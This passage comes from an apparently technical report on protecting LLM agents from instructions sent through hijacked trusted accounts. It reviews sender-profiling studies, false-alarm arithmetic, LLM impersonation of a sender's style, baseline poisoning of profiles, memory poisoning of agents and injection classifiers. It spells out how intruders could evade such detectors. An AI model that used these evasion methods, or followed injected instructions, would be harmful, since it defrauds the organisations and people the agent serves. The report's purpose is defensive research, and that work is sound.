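Services are the easiest senders to profile because they do few things and do them often. Suppose Ana's calendar has sent the agent 10,000 notifications, none containing an instruction to send a file. With α = 10 and a general rate of 1%, such an instruction would score 16.6 bits, well above the 12.0 for Ben's bank request. Format and schedule are also useful features for a service. A software update can change both suddenly, so the program should check the supplier's release notes for an update at that time before treating the change as an attack.

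Each device should have its own profile within its owner's account. If an attacker linked a new laptop to Ben's account, the laptop would start with an empty profile, and the program could treat it like a new sender instead of trusting it because of Ben's 400 messages. This works only if the chat platform passes the device's identity to the agent.

Another person's agent is the hardest sender to profile. Its style is little help in detecting a hijacking, and a harmless switch to a newer model can change it. Its requests vary with whatever its owner wants that day. A better feature is whether a message relates to the task the two agents are working on. Checking this could have exposed the share purchase in the Palo Alto Networks demonstration.

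### What a profile stores

A detailed profile of Ben would record when he works, where he travels, whom he writes to, how he writes and what he spends. *Privacy Considerations for Risk-Based Authentication Systems* (2023) examines login histories in light of the privacy principles in industry standards and legislation. Message profiles contain more than login histories do, and they cover people like Ben who work for someone else and may not know Ana's agent is keeping a record of them.

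Several of the systems limit the data they keep. IdentityMailer stores a list of feature values for each email instead of the text, and Stringhini and Thonnard consider the remaining privacy concerns minimal. That seems too optimistic, because the features include the addresses a person writes to and the hours when they write. The Berkeley laboratory withheld the text of the emails from the researchers and replaced names and addresses with keyed hashes, codes that stay the same for the same person but can't be reversed without a secret key. A program can still use the hashes to count how often two people write to each other, but it can't detect that a new address closely resembles an old one.

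Wiefling and colleagues found that a service can keep a shorter login history and still balance security with convenience. They also proposed replacing the IP address with the round-trip time between the server and the user's device, which roughly indicates the user's region and is hard for an attacker to fake without a device there. They had to delete their original data for privacy reasons and published an artificial dataset with the same statistical properties.

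The request profile requires the least stored data. The surprise formula uses only a count for each type of request and the total number of messages, so Ana's program can delete each message after counting it. It can also store amounts as broad ranges and hash account numbers. Style features are more sensitive and less useful for judging a one-line instruction, so Ana has little reason to store them if her agent mostly receives short requests. The agent should not be able to read or change the profiles, because an intruder who hijacked the agent could otherwise look up which requests would seem normal from Ben.

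## How well compromised senders have been detected so far

Most of the evidence on detecting hijacked accounts comes from tweets and emails that people sent to other people. The main studies appeared between 2013 and 2019, so they predate LLM agents. Their detectors caught most of the known attacks in their test data, often by looking for mass mailings and suspicious links, but an intruder doesn't need either to get an agent to pay one invoice.

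None of these studies tested a sender profile inside an LLM agent, but they show which signals revealed intruders and how much history a profile needs.

### Many accounts posting the same text

In *COMPA*, Egele, Stringhini and colleagues (2013) searched for hijacked accounts on Twitter and Facebook with a program of the same name. They collected 1.4 billion tweets over three months in 2011, about a tenth of all public tweets, and used 106 million Facebook posts from 2007 to 2009. The program built profiles only of accounts with at least ten earlier messages. Each profile covered the time of day, the app used, the language, the topic, the websites linked and the people addressed. On Facebook it also recorded how often the owner wrote to people outside their local network.

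COMPA grouped tweets from the same hour that shared four consecutive words or a link, and flagged a group only if enough of its messages did not fit their senders' profiles. The threshold was 77% for a group of ten and 32% for a group of 100, since a small group is more likely to be a coincidence. COMPA treated every account in a flagged group as hijacked, unless the messages came from a popular app that posts standard texts, such as Foursquare.

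When COMPA grouped tweets by shared words, it flagged 343,229 accounts. Egele and colleagues could not confirm that 12,382 of them (3.6%) were hijacked. They call these false positives, which corresponds to a precision of 96.4%. Because the 3.6% is a share of flagged accounts, it does not measure how likely COMPA is to flag a legitimate user. On Facebook the share was also 3.6%, after the researchers removed six popular apps that caused many false alarms.

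Grouping the messages prevented many false alarms. To look for missed attacks, the researchers also compared messages from 64,368 random users with the senders' profiles, without grouping them. About 4% of the messages did not match. The researchers set aside those from popular apps, inspected the other 2,191 by hand and found nothing malicious. Checking messages against profiles alone would therefore have raised about one false alarm for every 25 messages.

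The app used to send a message was the most informative feature on both networks. On Twitter it had a weight of 3.3 in the anomaly score, compared with 1.4 for the people addressed and 0.88 for the time of day. Twitter attaches the app's name to each message, so an attacker who posts through a malicious app can't make the tweet look as if it came from the owner's iPhone. The attacker would have to log in from a real iPhone, which Egele and colleagues consider impractical for a large campaign, though it is quite practical for an attack on one bookkeeper.

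### Single posts from hijacked news accounts

COMPA's grouping cannot catch an attacker who posts one message through one account, so Egele, Stringhini and colleagues tested the profile alone on well-known accounts with very regular habits (*Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks*, 2015).

One of these accounts belonged to the Associated Press. In April 2013, attackers used it to falsely report that an explosion in the White House had hurt President Obama. Automated trading programs reacted within seconds, and the S&P 500 share index fell by 1%, temporarily wiping out $136 billion. This was an early case of software acting on a false message from a trusted account.

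The attackers posted the tweet through Twitter's website, whereas AP normally used an app called SocialFlow. The tweet also had no link, although AP almost always included one. Only the hour and the language fitted AP's profile. COMPA also flagged false posts from the accounts of Fox News Politics, Skype and Yahoo News. None of the four posts contained a link, so a filter for malicious links would have missed them all.

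In July 2013, the restaurant chain Chipotle faked a hijacking of its own Twitter account for publicity. It posted twelve strange tweets, and several news sites believed an intruder had written them. COMPA correctly did not flag the tweets. They came through Chipotle's usual app and differed from COMPA's profile of the account only in mentioning no other users.

COMPA correctly accepted the Chipotle tweets, even though they read like an intruder's, because they came from the usual app and fitted most of the profile. For the same reasons, it could also accept messages that malware on Ben's own laptop sent to Ana's agent.

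Four attacks that had already made the news are too few to estimate a detection rate from. Egele and colleagues also found that ordinary users behave less consistently than large organisations, which makes false alarms more likely for them. A bookkeeper who sends an agent the same few kinds of instruction may behave more like a newsroom than an ordinary Twitter user, but that is a guess.

### Email checked against its owner's habits

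Stringhini and Thonnard tested IdentityMailer, their 2014 system for checking outgoing email, on 126,075 emails from 148 employees of the energy company Enron. Emails from hijacked accounts are hard to collect, so the researchers used malicious emails that a security company's customers had submitted. They put each Enron employee's address in the "From" field and tested whether IdentityMailer could detect that someone else had written the email. The attack emails included 546 spearphishing messages that the security company's own defences had missed.

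With 200 earlier emails from an employee, IdentityMailer caught about 80% of the attack emails, and with 1,000 it caught about 90%. It also challenged legitimate emails, on average one in 12 for employees with 1,000 earlier emails and one in 58 for those with 8,000. Stringhini and Thonnard cite an average of 33 emails per employee per day. At that rate, an employee would at first have to confirm their identity almost three times a day. After about a year of work, this would fall to once every two days.

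Writing style helped less than one might expect. With only the style features, IdentityMailer challenged 22% of legitimate emails after 1,000 messages and 9.8% after 8,000. Half the emails in the Enron collection were shorter than 100 words, so they contained little text for measuring style.

The test was easier than a real hijacking in one respect. The attackers wrote these emails to people at other companies, without access to the Enron mailboxes, so some of the 90% may reflect differences in business and subject matter rather than in author. An intruder who has read Ben's mail and asks about a real invoice would be harder to catch.

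Ho, Cidon and colleagues considered IdentityMailer's false-positive rate too high for practical use, because companies handle so many legitimate emails and so few attacks. They also mention a 2016 detector, based on who writes to whom, that flagged 20% to 40% of legitimate emails.

### Phishing links from colleagues

Detectors that look for phishing links had the lowest false-positive rates. Ho, Sharma and colleagues report that Directed Anomaly Scoring, the ranking method they tested at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, detected six of seven successful spearphishing campaigns and nine that had failed. Ho's conference slides (2017) give the total as 17 of 19 attacks, with a budget of ten alerts a day. The laboratory's security team typically dealt with about 240 alerts a day, so it could handle ten more.

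Ho, Cidon and colleagues reported a false-positive rate of 0.004% for the method. Across the laboratory's 370 million emails, that is about 14,800 false alarms, or some 870 for every attack detected. Only two of the attacks in the laboratory's data came from hijacked employee accounts, so detecting 17 out of 19 attacks is weak evidence of how well the method detects compromised senders. The method missed one attack because the phishing page was on Dropbox, which had a good reputation, and an encrypted connection hid the visit from the laboratory's monitoring.

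Ho, Cidon and colleagues then built a detector specifically for lateral phishing, in which an attacker uses a hijacked employee account to phish other people. It needs only an organisation's past emails, whereas the laboratory's detector also needs records of network traffic. The researchers trained it on 25.7 million emails from 52 organisations and tested it on 87.4 million later emails from those organisations and 40 others. They counted emails with the same sender and subject as one incident, so that one mass mailing wouldn't count hundreds of times.

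The detector found 96 of the 110 known incidents in the test data (87.3%). It raised 316 false alarms, fewer than four per million emails, for a precision of 23.3%. Of the 92 organisations, 44 had no false alarms in four months, while three had more than 40 each. Performance was much the same on the 40 new organisations, which suggests that the detector had not just learned the habits of the first 52.

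Nearly all of the detector's decisions depended on links and recipients:

| Feature | Share of the model's weight |
|---|---|
| How obscure the linked website is worldwide | 42% |
| Number of recipients | 34% |
| Similarity of the recipients to earlier groups of recipients | 17% |
| Words common in phishing emails | 6% |
| How rarely the organisation's employees link to the website | 1% |

Of the 22 incidents that the detector missed in the training and test data, 12 used malicious attachments, which it was not designed to catch.

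Sending time could have helped in only a few cases. Of 180 incidents, 18 fell outside the hours when the account's owner had sent email in the previous month, and 15 came from accounts that had sent nothing in that month.

Most of these attackers made little use of what was in the mailbox, and only 7% of the incidents had content specific to the recipient or the organisation. Recipients replied to 107 of the 154 hijacked accounts, and in 27 cases the attacker wrote back to reassure them. Thirty attackers deleted the phishing emails or the replies within 30 seconds, which hid the messages from the account's owner.

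Some of the same researchers also worked on payment fraud. Cidon, Gavish and colleagues (2019) presented their detector, BEC-Guard, in *High Precision Detection of Business Email Compromise*. Payment fraud resembles the threat to Ana's agent more closely than a link to a fake login page does.

### Language models that judge login records

In *From Noise to Signal*, Henshaw and Karmakar (2026) used three language models to find suspicious logins. They set up a monitored Linux computer and a second computer to attack it, and generated 75 scenarios of normal, borderline and anomalous login activity. They gave the models a description of each scenario, seven behavioural cues and a six-point severity scale. For comparison, they also ran two existing monitoring tools, Wazuh, which applies predefined rules, and OpenSearch, which looks for statistical deviations from earlier activity.

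The best model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. The published accuracy and detection rates imply these counts:

| Detector | Detected, of 51 anomalous scenarios | Wrongly flagged, of 24 normal scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 | 2 |
| Wazuh | 16 | 1 |
| OpenSearch | 13 | 0 |

Llama's lead was greatest in the 20 borderline scenarios, where it detected 16, compared with four for Wazuh and three for OpenSearch. Another model, GPT-OSS 20B, gave a valid answer in only five of these 20 scenarios, so a security team can depend on a language model only if it also produces correctly formatted output consistently.

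Two false alarms in 24 scenarios give a false-positive rate of 8%, but with so few scenarios the true rate could be between about 1% and 27%. The models may also have had an advantage because a written description with a list of cues could already point to what was odd.

Henshaw and Karmakar focused on signs such as repeated login attempts and rotating network addresses. A thief with Ben's session token doesn't have to log in. Ben's mail provider and employer hold his login records, so either could still use the method to detect other intrusions.

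The agent's developer could instead give a second language model a summary of Ben's earlier requests and ask it to judge a new one. To keep injected instructions away from this model, the developer should show it only the summary and the proposed tool call. Henshaw and Karmakar's results don't show how well this would work.

### Attacks that nobody reported

A detection rate requires a count of all the attacks, including those that nobody noticed. The studies worked around this in different ways.

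Egele and colleagues inspected flagged groups of tweets by hand. When they labelled accounts for training, they followed links to see whether they led to phishing pages, and looked for sudden switches from personal news to offers of free gadgets. Three months after the experiment, 24% of the tweets that COMPA had attributed to hijacked accounts were still online, compared with 82% of those in groups it had classified as harmless. Almost all the flagged accounts still existed, which suggests that Twitter or the owners had deleted the tweets after real hijackings.

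That check supports COMPA's precision, but not its detection rate. Egele and colleagues wrote in 2015 that COMPA misses roughly 4% of compromised accounts, citing their 2013 analysis. The 4% in that analysis appears to be the share of random users' messages that did not fit the profile, which is not a miss rate. The number of hijackings COMPA missed is unknown.

Ho, Cidon and colleagues combined reports from users and security staff with what their own detectors found. In the test data, people had reported 61 incidents. The detector found 47 of these and another 49 that nobody had reported. The headline detection rate of 87.3% includes those 49 as successes but leaves out any incident that both the users and the detector missed. Among the reported incidents alone, the detection rate was 77%.

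The overlap between the two lists allows a rough estimate of how many incidents escaped both. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If users and the detector found incidents independently of each other, the total number would be

61 × 96 / 47 ≈ 125

The estimate of 125 incidents is 15 more than the 110 known. But the two lists were not independent, because users and the detector both find mass mailings more easily than a careful message to one person. The true total is therefore probably higher than 125, and many of the missing attacks would be targeted, like a payment request from Ben's account. Ho, Cidon and colleagues acknowledge that their data doesn't capture narrowly targeted attacks.

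The results of the five detectors can't be ranked, because they counted different things:

| Detector | Test data | Detected | False alarms | Where the known attacks came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPA on Twitter | 1.4 billion tweets | Unknown share | 3.6% of flagged accounts | Manual inspection of flagged groups |
| IdentityMailer | Email of 148 Enron employees | About 90% of emails, with 1,000 earlier ones | 1 in 12 legitimate emails | Attacks on other companies, with the sender changed |
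| Directed Anomaly Scoring | 370 million emails at one laboratory | 17 of 19 attacks | 0.004% of emails | Known incidents and the detector's own finds |
| Lateral phishing detector | 87.4 million emails at 92 organisations | 96 of 110 incidents | 0.00036% of emails | User reports and the detectors' own finds |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75 login scenarios | 45 of 51 scenarios | 2 of 24 scenarios | Staged by the researchers |

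The IdentityMailer and Llama tests are the only two in which the researchers knew about every attack, because they had set up the attacks themselves.

### Signals that an agent could use

The lateral phishing detector would do little to help Ana. A payment request from Ben's account would look normal on the link and recipient features, which make up 94% of the model's weight, and only the phishing vocabulary might stand out. The detector's false-positive rate is very low because it targets a narrow type of attack, so Ana can't expect the same rate from a detector for unusual requests in general.

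COMPA's best signal, the app, could work better on chat platforms where the agent can see which app sent each message. Email often has a header that names the sending program, but the sender's software fills it in, so an intruder can forge it. An attacker's linked device may run the same app as Ben's phone, so a device identifier would be more useful than the app's name.

None of these detectors profiled what a sender asked the recipient to do. The nearest equivalent was COMPA's topic feature, which had the lowest weight on Twitter, at 0.39. A profile of requests may work much better, because COMPA recognised topics only from hashtags, which many tweets lack, whereas every request to an agent ends in a precise tool call. None of these studies tested this.

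Ana can't use COMPA's grouping because she sees only the messages her own agent receives, but a company that runs agents for many customers could. If the same unusual instruction arrived from dozens of trusted senders within an hour, the cause would more likely be a worm or a widely forwarded document than dozens of people changing their habits at once. Grouping would help against the self-spreading attacks that researchers have demonstrated on email assistants, but not against a single request to change one supplier's bank details.

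The studies also differ on how much history is enough. COMPA built profiles from as few as ten messages, although its false alarms became rarer with more history, and it could use grouping to filter them out. IdentityMailer judged each email separately and needed a history of about 1,000 emails. Ben's 400 messages lie between the two. A profile of his requests has far fewer features than the hundreds IdentityMailer used, so it may need less history, but it also provides less information for detecting an impostor.

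Ben's employer is better placed than Ana to use IdentityMailer's approach. If it did, Ana's agent would be safer without building a profile itself, but only from intruders who send messages through the employer's mail system.

### The missing test inside an agent

ClawSafety tested agents without sender histories. The detectors in the older studies had these histories, but they protected people. A test of sender profiles in an agent would have to combine an agent with sender histories.

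*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) classifies 116 papers published up to April 2026 by the part of the agent they concern and by how long the attack takes to unfold. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests attacks that carry over from one session to another. Chu uses this category for attacks that persist through the agent's memory, not for hijacked senders. But a benchmark for sender profiles would also have to run over many sessions, since a profile takes weeks or months to build.

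Chu classified all the papers alone. The survey's search largely excluded company reports and security conference talks, so some commercial products may already monitor senders in ways the survey doesn't cover.

The survey also cites MINJA, an attack that plants false entries in an agent's memory through ordinary queries and succeeds 98.2% of the time. A sender profile kept in that memory could be open to a similar attack.

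A realistic test would start with several months of real instructions from an agent's senders. Testers would read one sender's messages, as an intruder could, and write requests from that sender's account. The researchers would run the agent with and without the profile and compare how many harmful actions it completed. They would know about every attack because they had commissioned it, and the attacks would fit the account better than the emails in the IdentityMailer test.

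Such a test would also need many legitimate messages. Even if the detector raised no false alarms, it would take about 300 independent legitimate messages to show with 95% confidence that its false-positive rate is below 1%. Showing a rate as low as the lateral phishing detector's would take more than 800,000 messages, or over 2,000 senders like Ben at 400 messages each.

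## False alarms and attackers who imitate the sender

Malicious messages from trusted senders are so rare that even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. An intruder who can read a sender's old messages can also avoid triggering some of the signals the detector relies on. The detector can reduce both problems, but not eliminate them, by scoring only requests for consequential actions and giving the most weight to signals that are hard to fake.

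### Precision when attacks are rare

Suppose that an organisation's agent reads 73,000 messages a year from trusted senders, or 200 a day, and that five of them are malicious. A detector that catches 90% of attacks finds 4.5 of the five in an average year. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are malicious, is

precision = d·m / (d·m + f·g)

where d is the detection rate, m the number of malicious messages, f the false-positive rate and g the number of legitimate messages. The result depends mainly on f and on how many messages the detector scores:

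| Messages scored | False-positive rate | False alarms a year | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 73,000 | 1% | 730 | 0.6% |
| All 73,000 | 0.01% | 7 | 38% |
| The 1,460 that request a consequential action | 1% | 15 | 24% |

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects network break-ins, and concluded that the false alarm rate is what limits its performance. Axelsson gave the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives among the many healthy people far outnumber the real cases.

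The same arithmetic applies to Ben's request to change bank details. A message from an intruder was 820 times as likely to contain such a request as a message from Ben, but with five malicious messages in 73,000, the chance that an intruder sent this one is only about 5%.

For half of the alerts to be real, the detector in this example would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 16,000. Of the detectors tested so far, only phishing-link detectors have reached a rate that low. If the detector scores only the 2% of messages that request a consequential action, a rate of about 1 in 320 is enough.

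The third row of the table assumes that all five malicious messages are among the 1,460 that the detector scores. Scoring fewer messages can miss harm done through ordinary-looking requests. If two of the five attackers only ask the agent for information that nobody thought to classify as private, the detector catches 2.7 attacks instead of 4.5, and its precision drops to 16%. The list of consequential actions therefore matters as much as the scoring. The program can recover some of the missed attacks by adding every message to the sender's running sum but raising an alert only when a consequential request arrives.

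All these figures also depend on the number of attacks, which few organisations know. With one malicious message a year instead of five, precision in the third row would be about 6%.

### Setting the threshold

Low precision is tolerable when checking is cheap and an undetected attack is expensive. Suppose a request from Ben to transfer €2,400 has a 5% chance of being fraudulent. The expected loss is €120, while a phone call to Ben might cost €5 in staff time. The call is worth making even though about 19 out of 20 such calls would find nothing wrong.

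The developer can apply this by having the program raise an alert when the chance of an attack, multiplied by the loss, exceeds the cost of a check. If a check costs €5, the program would raise an alert for a €2,400 payment when the chance of an attack is above about 0.2%, but for a €50 payment only when it is above 10%. A single threshold for all requests would therefore be too strict for small payments or too lax for large ones.

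The rule doesn't account for how false alarms affect the people who handle them. *Intrusion Detection*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, warns that frequent false alarms can lead people to disable or ignore a system. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma, in which acting on every signal is costly and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. An organisation can limit the problem by deciding how many alerts its staff can investigate properly each week and reserving those investigations for the requests with the highest expected loss. Staff can easily handle 15 false alarms a year, but at 730 they would have to investigate two a day and would almost never find an attack.

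### Copying a sender's style

An intruder who controls Ben's mailbox can give his messages to a language model as samples of the style to imitate, as Barracuda's testers did with Copilot. Authorship verification software could detect the imitation. It compares a questioned text with texts a person is known to have written and estimates whether the same person wrote both.

In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite other people's emails, text messages and tweets in the style of a target author. They tried four kinds of prompt, from a single sentence to one that had the model draft several versions and vote on the best. Six verification methods rejected most of the imitations, and no kind of prompt was consistently better than the others. Confidence was lowest for email, the most relevant of the three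 for an agent like Ana's.

Two of the neural methods rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected texts that other people had written. Zeng and Nini found a likely reason, which is that people repeat their favourite words and phrases, whereas GPT-4o's vocabulary was more varied. The methods may therefore have been partly detecting that a machine wrote the text. Ana can't count on this, because Ben's genuine instructions will also look machine-written if he drafts them with an AI assistant, and a short message that an intruder types by hand will not.

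In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six models newer than GPT-4o on Amazon product reviews. They gave each model three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in total, and asked it to review a different kind of product. An imitation succeeded if its distance from the person's real reviews, as measured by the verification software, was below the threshold that best separates same-author pairs from different-author pairs.

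| Model | Successful imitations |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% |

Gemini did well largely by copying. With each type of prompt, its reviews contained about 700 sentences that matched the samples exactly, compared with 58 exact matches between different reviews by the same people. It copied even when the prompt told it not to. Gupta and Ishihara reasonably decline to call this imitation of style, but the difference doesn't matter to an intruder, who can easily sound like Ben by reusing his sentences.

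They also found that people who write consistently are easier to imitate, a relationship that held clearly for five of the six models. This is a problem for sender profiles, because consistent senders also cause the fewest false alarms. Having an unusual style made no reliable difference to how easily someone could be imitated. The 100 reviewers in the test were the most consistent of 2,144, so imitations of typical writers would probably succeed less often.

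None of these imitators tried to find out what the software checked. *Masks and Mimicry* (Alperin, Leekha and colleagues, 2025) studied attackers who target a verification system. According to Gupta and Ishihara, these attackers' impersonations succeeded up to 78% of the time with open-source models. This is a maximum, but it is the more relevant figure for an intruder who knows which detector the organisation uses and can test drafts against it.

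The questioned texts in these experiments were also much longer than most instructions to an agent. The reviews were 600 to 900 words long, and Zeng and Nini combined enough tweets to make 500 tokens. An intruder can copy a one-line payment request without a language model.

### Imitations judged by people who know the sender

Many alerts end with a person reading the message and deciding whether it sounds like the sender. *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) tested how well acquaintances can do this by having 114 participants hold three-minute text chats with either someone they knew or a model imitating that person.

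The best imitator was Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers had fine-tuned on the person's own messages and connected to a store of their memories. Participants took it for the real person in 44% of chats. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model given only a prompt, passed in 25%. Real people passed in only 71%, so participants often doubted their own friends.

Training cost less than $5 in computing. With 500 training examples, the small model already did as well as the prompted Claude, and someone in Ben's position has probably sent more messages than that from his mailbox. The trained models tended to change the subject abruptly, which could expose them in a conversation but hardly in a single instruction.

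Two later studies used about ten years of one person's messages. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), strangers chose some of the imitations at least as often as the real replies, but acquaintances chose the real replies most often. Only five strangers and seven acquaintances took part. In *Who are you? The Personal Imitation Game* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), friends and colleagues chatted with two participants at once and guessed which was the real person. They picked the real person over the machine in 13 of 20 rounds, and the machine over a human friend imitating that person in 7 of 10, but neither result differs reliably from random guessing.

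People who know the sender can therefore sometimes tell when a message is an imitation, but not reliably enough to protect a payment. If Ana's program flags a message from Ben's account, she should not clear the alert just because the message sounds like him.

The program should be equally cautious about a good match. Suppose Ben's real messages match his style profile 90% of the time. If only 10% of intruders' messages matched, a match would lower the anomaly score by 3.2 bits, which could offset a fairly suspicious request. If 78% of them match, a match should lower the score by only 0.2 bits, which is almost no reassurance. A mismatch would still raise the score by 1.1 bits, a weaker warning than the 3.2 bits it would add in the 10% case. A developer who can't measure how well current models imitate Ben could therefore let style raise the score but never lower it.

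### Copying a sender's other habits

Stringhini and Thonnard tested IdentityMailer against attackers who copied an employee's sending habits as well as writing style. They altered their attack emails to go out at the employee's busiest hour, go to the employee's most frequent contact, and use the employee's 20 most common function words and business terms in their usual proportions. With all three changes, an average of 8.4% more emails got through. For employees with 1,000 earlier emails, IdentityMailer still blocked about 82%.

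For 65 of the 148 employees, the imitation made the altered emails easier to catch than the originals. An intruder can see an employee's habits but not which ones colleagues share. Copying a shared habit doesn't help, and overusing a common word may make other differences more obvious.

This protection is weaker for Ana's agent because the intruder may find copies of every message in its profile of Ben in his "Sent" folder. The intruder doesn't know the rates among other senders, but can count Ben's requests and stay within his usual pattern. The 2014 test also changed words mechanically, and a current language model would change them far more smoothly.

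An intruder might also resend one of Ben's old messages. Stringhini and Thonnard suggest asking for proof of identity whenever a new email has exactly the same features as an earlier one. This check would cause constant false alarms for an agent, since Ben may use the same few words every week. But a resent message can only repeat an old request, so the agent can prevent most of the harm by refusing to pay the same invoice twice.

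### Requests the sender normally makes

Attackers can best evade a request profile by asking only for what the sender normally asks for. ClawSafety's attacks already worked better when the request suited the sender's job, and a request profile gives attackers another reason to choose such requests. If half of Ben's 400 messages ask the agent to pay an invoice, another such request has a surprise of only about 1 bit, whoever wrote it.

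A thief gains nothing from a payment to an account they don't control, so the destination can still reveal a fraudulent request. The program should compare each destination with every account the organisation has paid before, not just those Ben has paid, because he may be covering for a colleague. An account that is new to the whole organisation is rarer and more suspicious than one that is new only to Ben.

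Genuine suppliers also open accounts and change banks. If 100 of the organisation's consequential requests each year name an account it has never paid, verifying them all takes about two checks a week. The check works however well the attacker writes, but it fails if the attacker also controls an existing supplier's account or colludes with the supplier.

Theft of information is much harder to detect. If Ben regularly asks for a list of unpaid invoices, an intruder can ask for the same list in the same words and read the answer in Ben's mailbox. The agent sends the list to its usual destination, and each such request lowers the running sum. The program can limit the loss by counting how much data the agent sends to each account. If an account normally receives two lists a month, the program can detect an intruder who collects 20, but not one who asks for only two.

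Sensitive data that Ben doesn't routinely need is better protected. A request for the customer database would stand out against his profile, even though the reply would go to his usual address.

### Baseline poisoning

A patient attacker can also change what counts as normal. In baseline poisoning, the attacker sends unusual requests that the program accepts and learns from, so that a later attack looks familiar. If Ben's profile adds requests to change bank details as they arrive, each one makes the next less surprising:

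| Earlier requests of this type in Ben's profile | Surprise of the next one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 bits |
| 1 | 8.5 bits |
| 2 | 7.6 bits |
| 5 | 6.3 bits |

After five requests of this type, the likelihood ratio falls from 820 to about 16. The first request lowers it the most, because the program then has evidence that Ben makes such requests.

That first request has to get past the detector at 12.0 bits. It may succeed if it is something harmless, such as a correction to a misspelled bank name that the program files under the same type as a new account number. A staff member who checks it will find nothing wrong and may mark the alert as false, which trains the program to accept the next request of that type.

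Giving recent messages more weight makes poisoning easier. If a message's weight halves with every 100 newer messages, five requests reduce the surprise from 10.5 bits to 4.9.

IdentityMailer automatically adds any email that fits an employee's profile to that profile, so an intruder whose emails stay just below the threshold for flagging could shift it a little at a time. Stringhini and Thonnard write that the identity check ensures the profile is updated only with the employee's real emails, but the check applies only to flagged emails. They did not test this kind of gradual attack.

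A sender's profile is safer if it learns only from messages that the sender has confirmed through another channel, or that are several weeks old with no compromise reported. If a takeover is discovered, the program can then discard every message that arrived after the takeover began. In the Drift breach, investigators confirmed the email access 19 days after it happened, so a 30-day delay would have kept messages sent with the stolen tokens out of a profile. The same delay would have been too short for the intrusion into Salesloft's development platform, which lasted months.

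With ageing, new kinds of request after a sender's real change of job keep raising alerts for 30 days unless someone confirms them. The program can also make slow poisoning take longer by keeping an older copy of the profile, scoring each message against both versions and using the higher score.

### Cheap and costly signals

Writing style has never been very hard to fake. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) describes a 2009 experiment in which ordinary people read 2,500 words by the novelist Cormac McCarthy and then wrote about their day in his style. Two of the attribution programs credited McCarthy with the imitations half the time. Language models let attackers attempt this faster, at a cost close to zero, and against private people whose mailboxes contain enough writing to imitate. However, *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) concludes that models still struggle with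 the implicit style of everyday authors.

Other signals require the intruder to obtain something that isn't in the mailbox. A device key, for example, is a cryptographic key that signs what a phone or laptop sends and stays inside that device, so the intruder can't get it by reading Ben's mail.

| Signal | What an intruder in Ben's mailbox needs to fake it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Style and tone | His sent messages and a language model | Very low |
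| Usual hour | A scheduled message | Very low |
| Names, amounts and dates of real transactions | His recent correspondence | Very low |
| Name of the sending program in an email header | A line of text | Very low |
| Usual network or region | A connection near him | Low to moderate |
| Usual type of request | The list of his earlier requests | Low, but it limits what the intruder can gain |
| Key of a device he has used for months | The device itself, or malware on it | High |
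| Payment account the organisation already uses | Control of a supplier's account | High |

The age of a device key matters as well as its validity, because a laptop that an attacker links to Ben's account gets a valid new key. Malware on Ben's old phone can use the old key, so neither check detects it. The payment's destination is still a useful signal in both cases, because the thief needs the money to arrive somewhere they control.

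Adding all the signals into one suspicion score is risky because some are much easier to fake than others. An intruder could write in Ben's style, at his usual hour, about a real invoice, and these easily faked signals could offset the suspicion raised by a new bank account. A developer can prevent this by letting only hard-to-fake signals lower the score. An odd request could then become somewhat less suspicious if it came with a familiar device key, but not because of a familiar greeting.

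### The sceptical case

A sceptic would say that such detection raises too many false alarms to be usable and is too easy to evade. At a 1% false-positive rate, 99.4% of the alerts in the example are false when the detector scores every message, and staff will soon stop reading them. The attackers it misses are the careful ones, who read the mailbox first and so do the most harm. A profile might even make the organisation less safe if people stop questioning the messages it passes.

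The sceptic's objection holds for a detector that scores every message and relies heavily on style. False alarms are manageable when the detector scores only consequential requests, but the estimate of 15 a year assumes a 1% false-alarm rate that nobody has yet demonstrated for requests to an agent. At IdentityMailer's rate of one in 12, there would be about 120 a year.

Attackers can evade the detector by imitating the sender, but this restricts what they can ask for. If there is no profile of Ben's usual requests, an intruder in his account can ask the agent to do anything it is able to do, such as pay a new account, export the customer database or delete records. If there is a profile, the intruder must avoid an alert by keeping to requests that Ben makes, at his usual rate, with destinations that the organisation already knows. Most of what the intruder can still obtain is information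 that Ben already receives, and much of that is in his mailbox anyway.

The intruder can widen these limits through poisoning, but that takes time. The longer it takes, the more likely it is that Ben will notice a strange device or his employer will discover the break-in.

Fixed rules could impose some of the same limits without a profile. An organisation can require confirmation for every new bank account, whoever asks, and an intruder can't change that rule by sending more messages. A profile is more useful for requests that are routine for one sender and unusual for another. The sales manager may export the customer database every Monday, so a rule that stopped every export would interrupt her each week. The same request from Ben would be his first in 400 messages.

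## Checks that do not depend on who sent the message

Sender profiling compares a request with what that sender usually asks for. Other checks ignore the sender's history and examine the text of a message, the agent's actions, or the source of the data behind an action. These checks can work well when an honest sender passes on hidden instructions, but they are much less effective when an intruder takes over the account of someone authorised to instruct the agent, because they mostly treat requests from that account as legitimate.

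### Finding the passage that steers the agent

The simplest text detectors are classifiers that look for wording typical of an injection. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) tested two widely available ones. ProtectAI's classifier caught 44.6% of English attacks and flagged 2.1% of harmless English texts, but it also flagged 97.5% of harmless Kurdish texts. Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 raised no false alarms but caught only about 1% of attacks in any language.

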